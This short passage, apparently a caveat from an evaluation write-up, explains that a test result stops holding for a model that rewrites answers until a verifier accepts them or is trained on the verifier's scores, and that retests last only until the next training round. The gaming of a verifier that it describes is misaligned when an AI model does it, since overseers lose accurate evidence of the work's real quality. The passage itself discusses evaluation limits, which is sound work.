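The test result doesn't apply to a model that rewrites its answers until the verifier accepts them, or to one trained on the verifier's scores. A developer can repeat the test on solutions written after that training, but the new result holds only until the next round of training.
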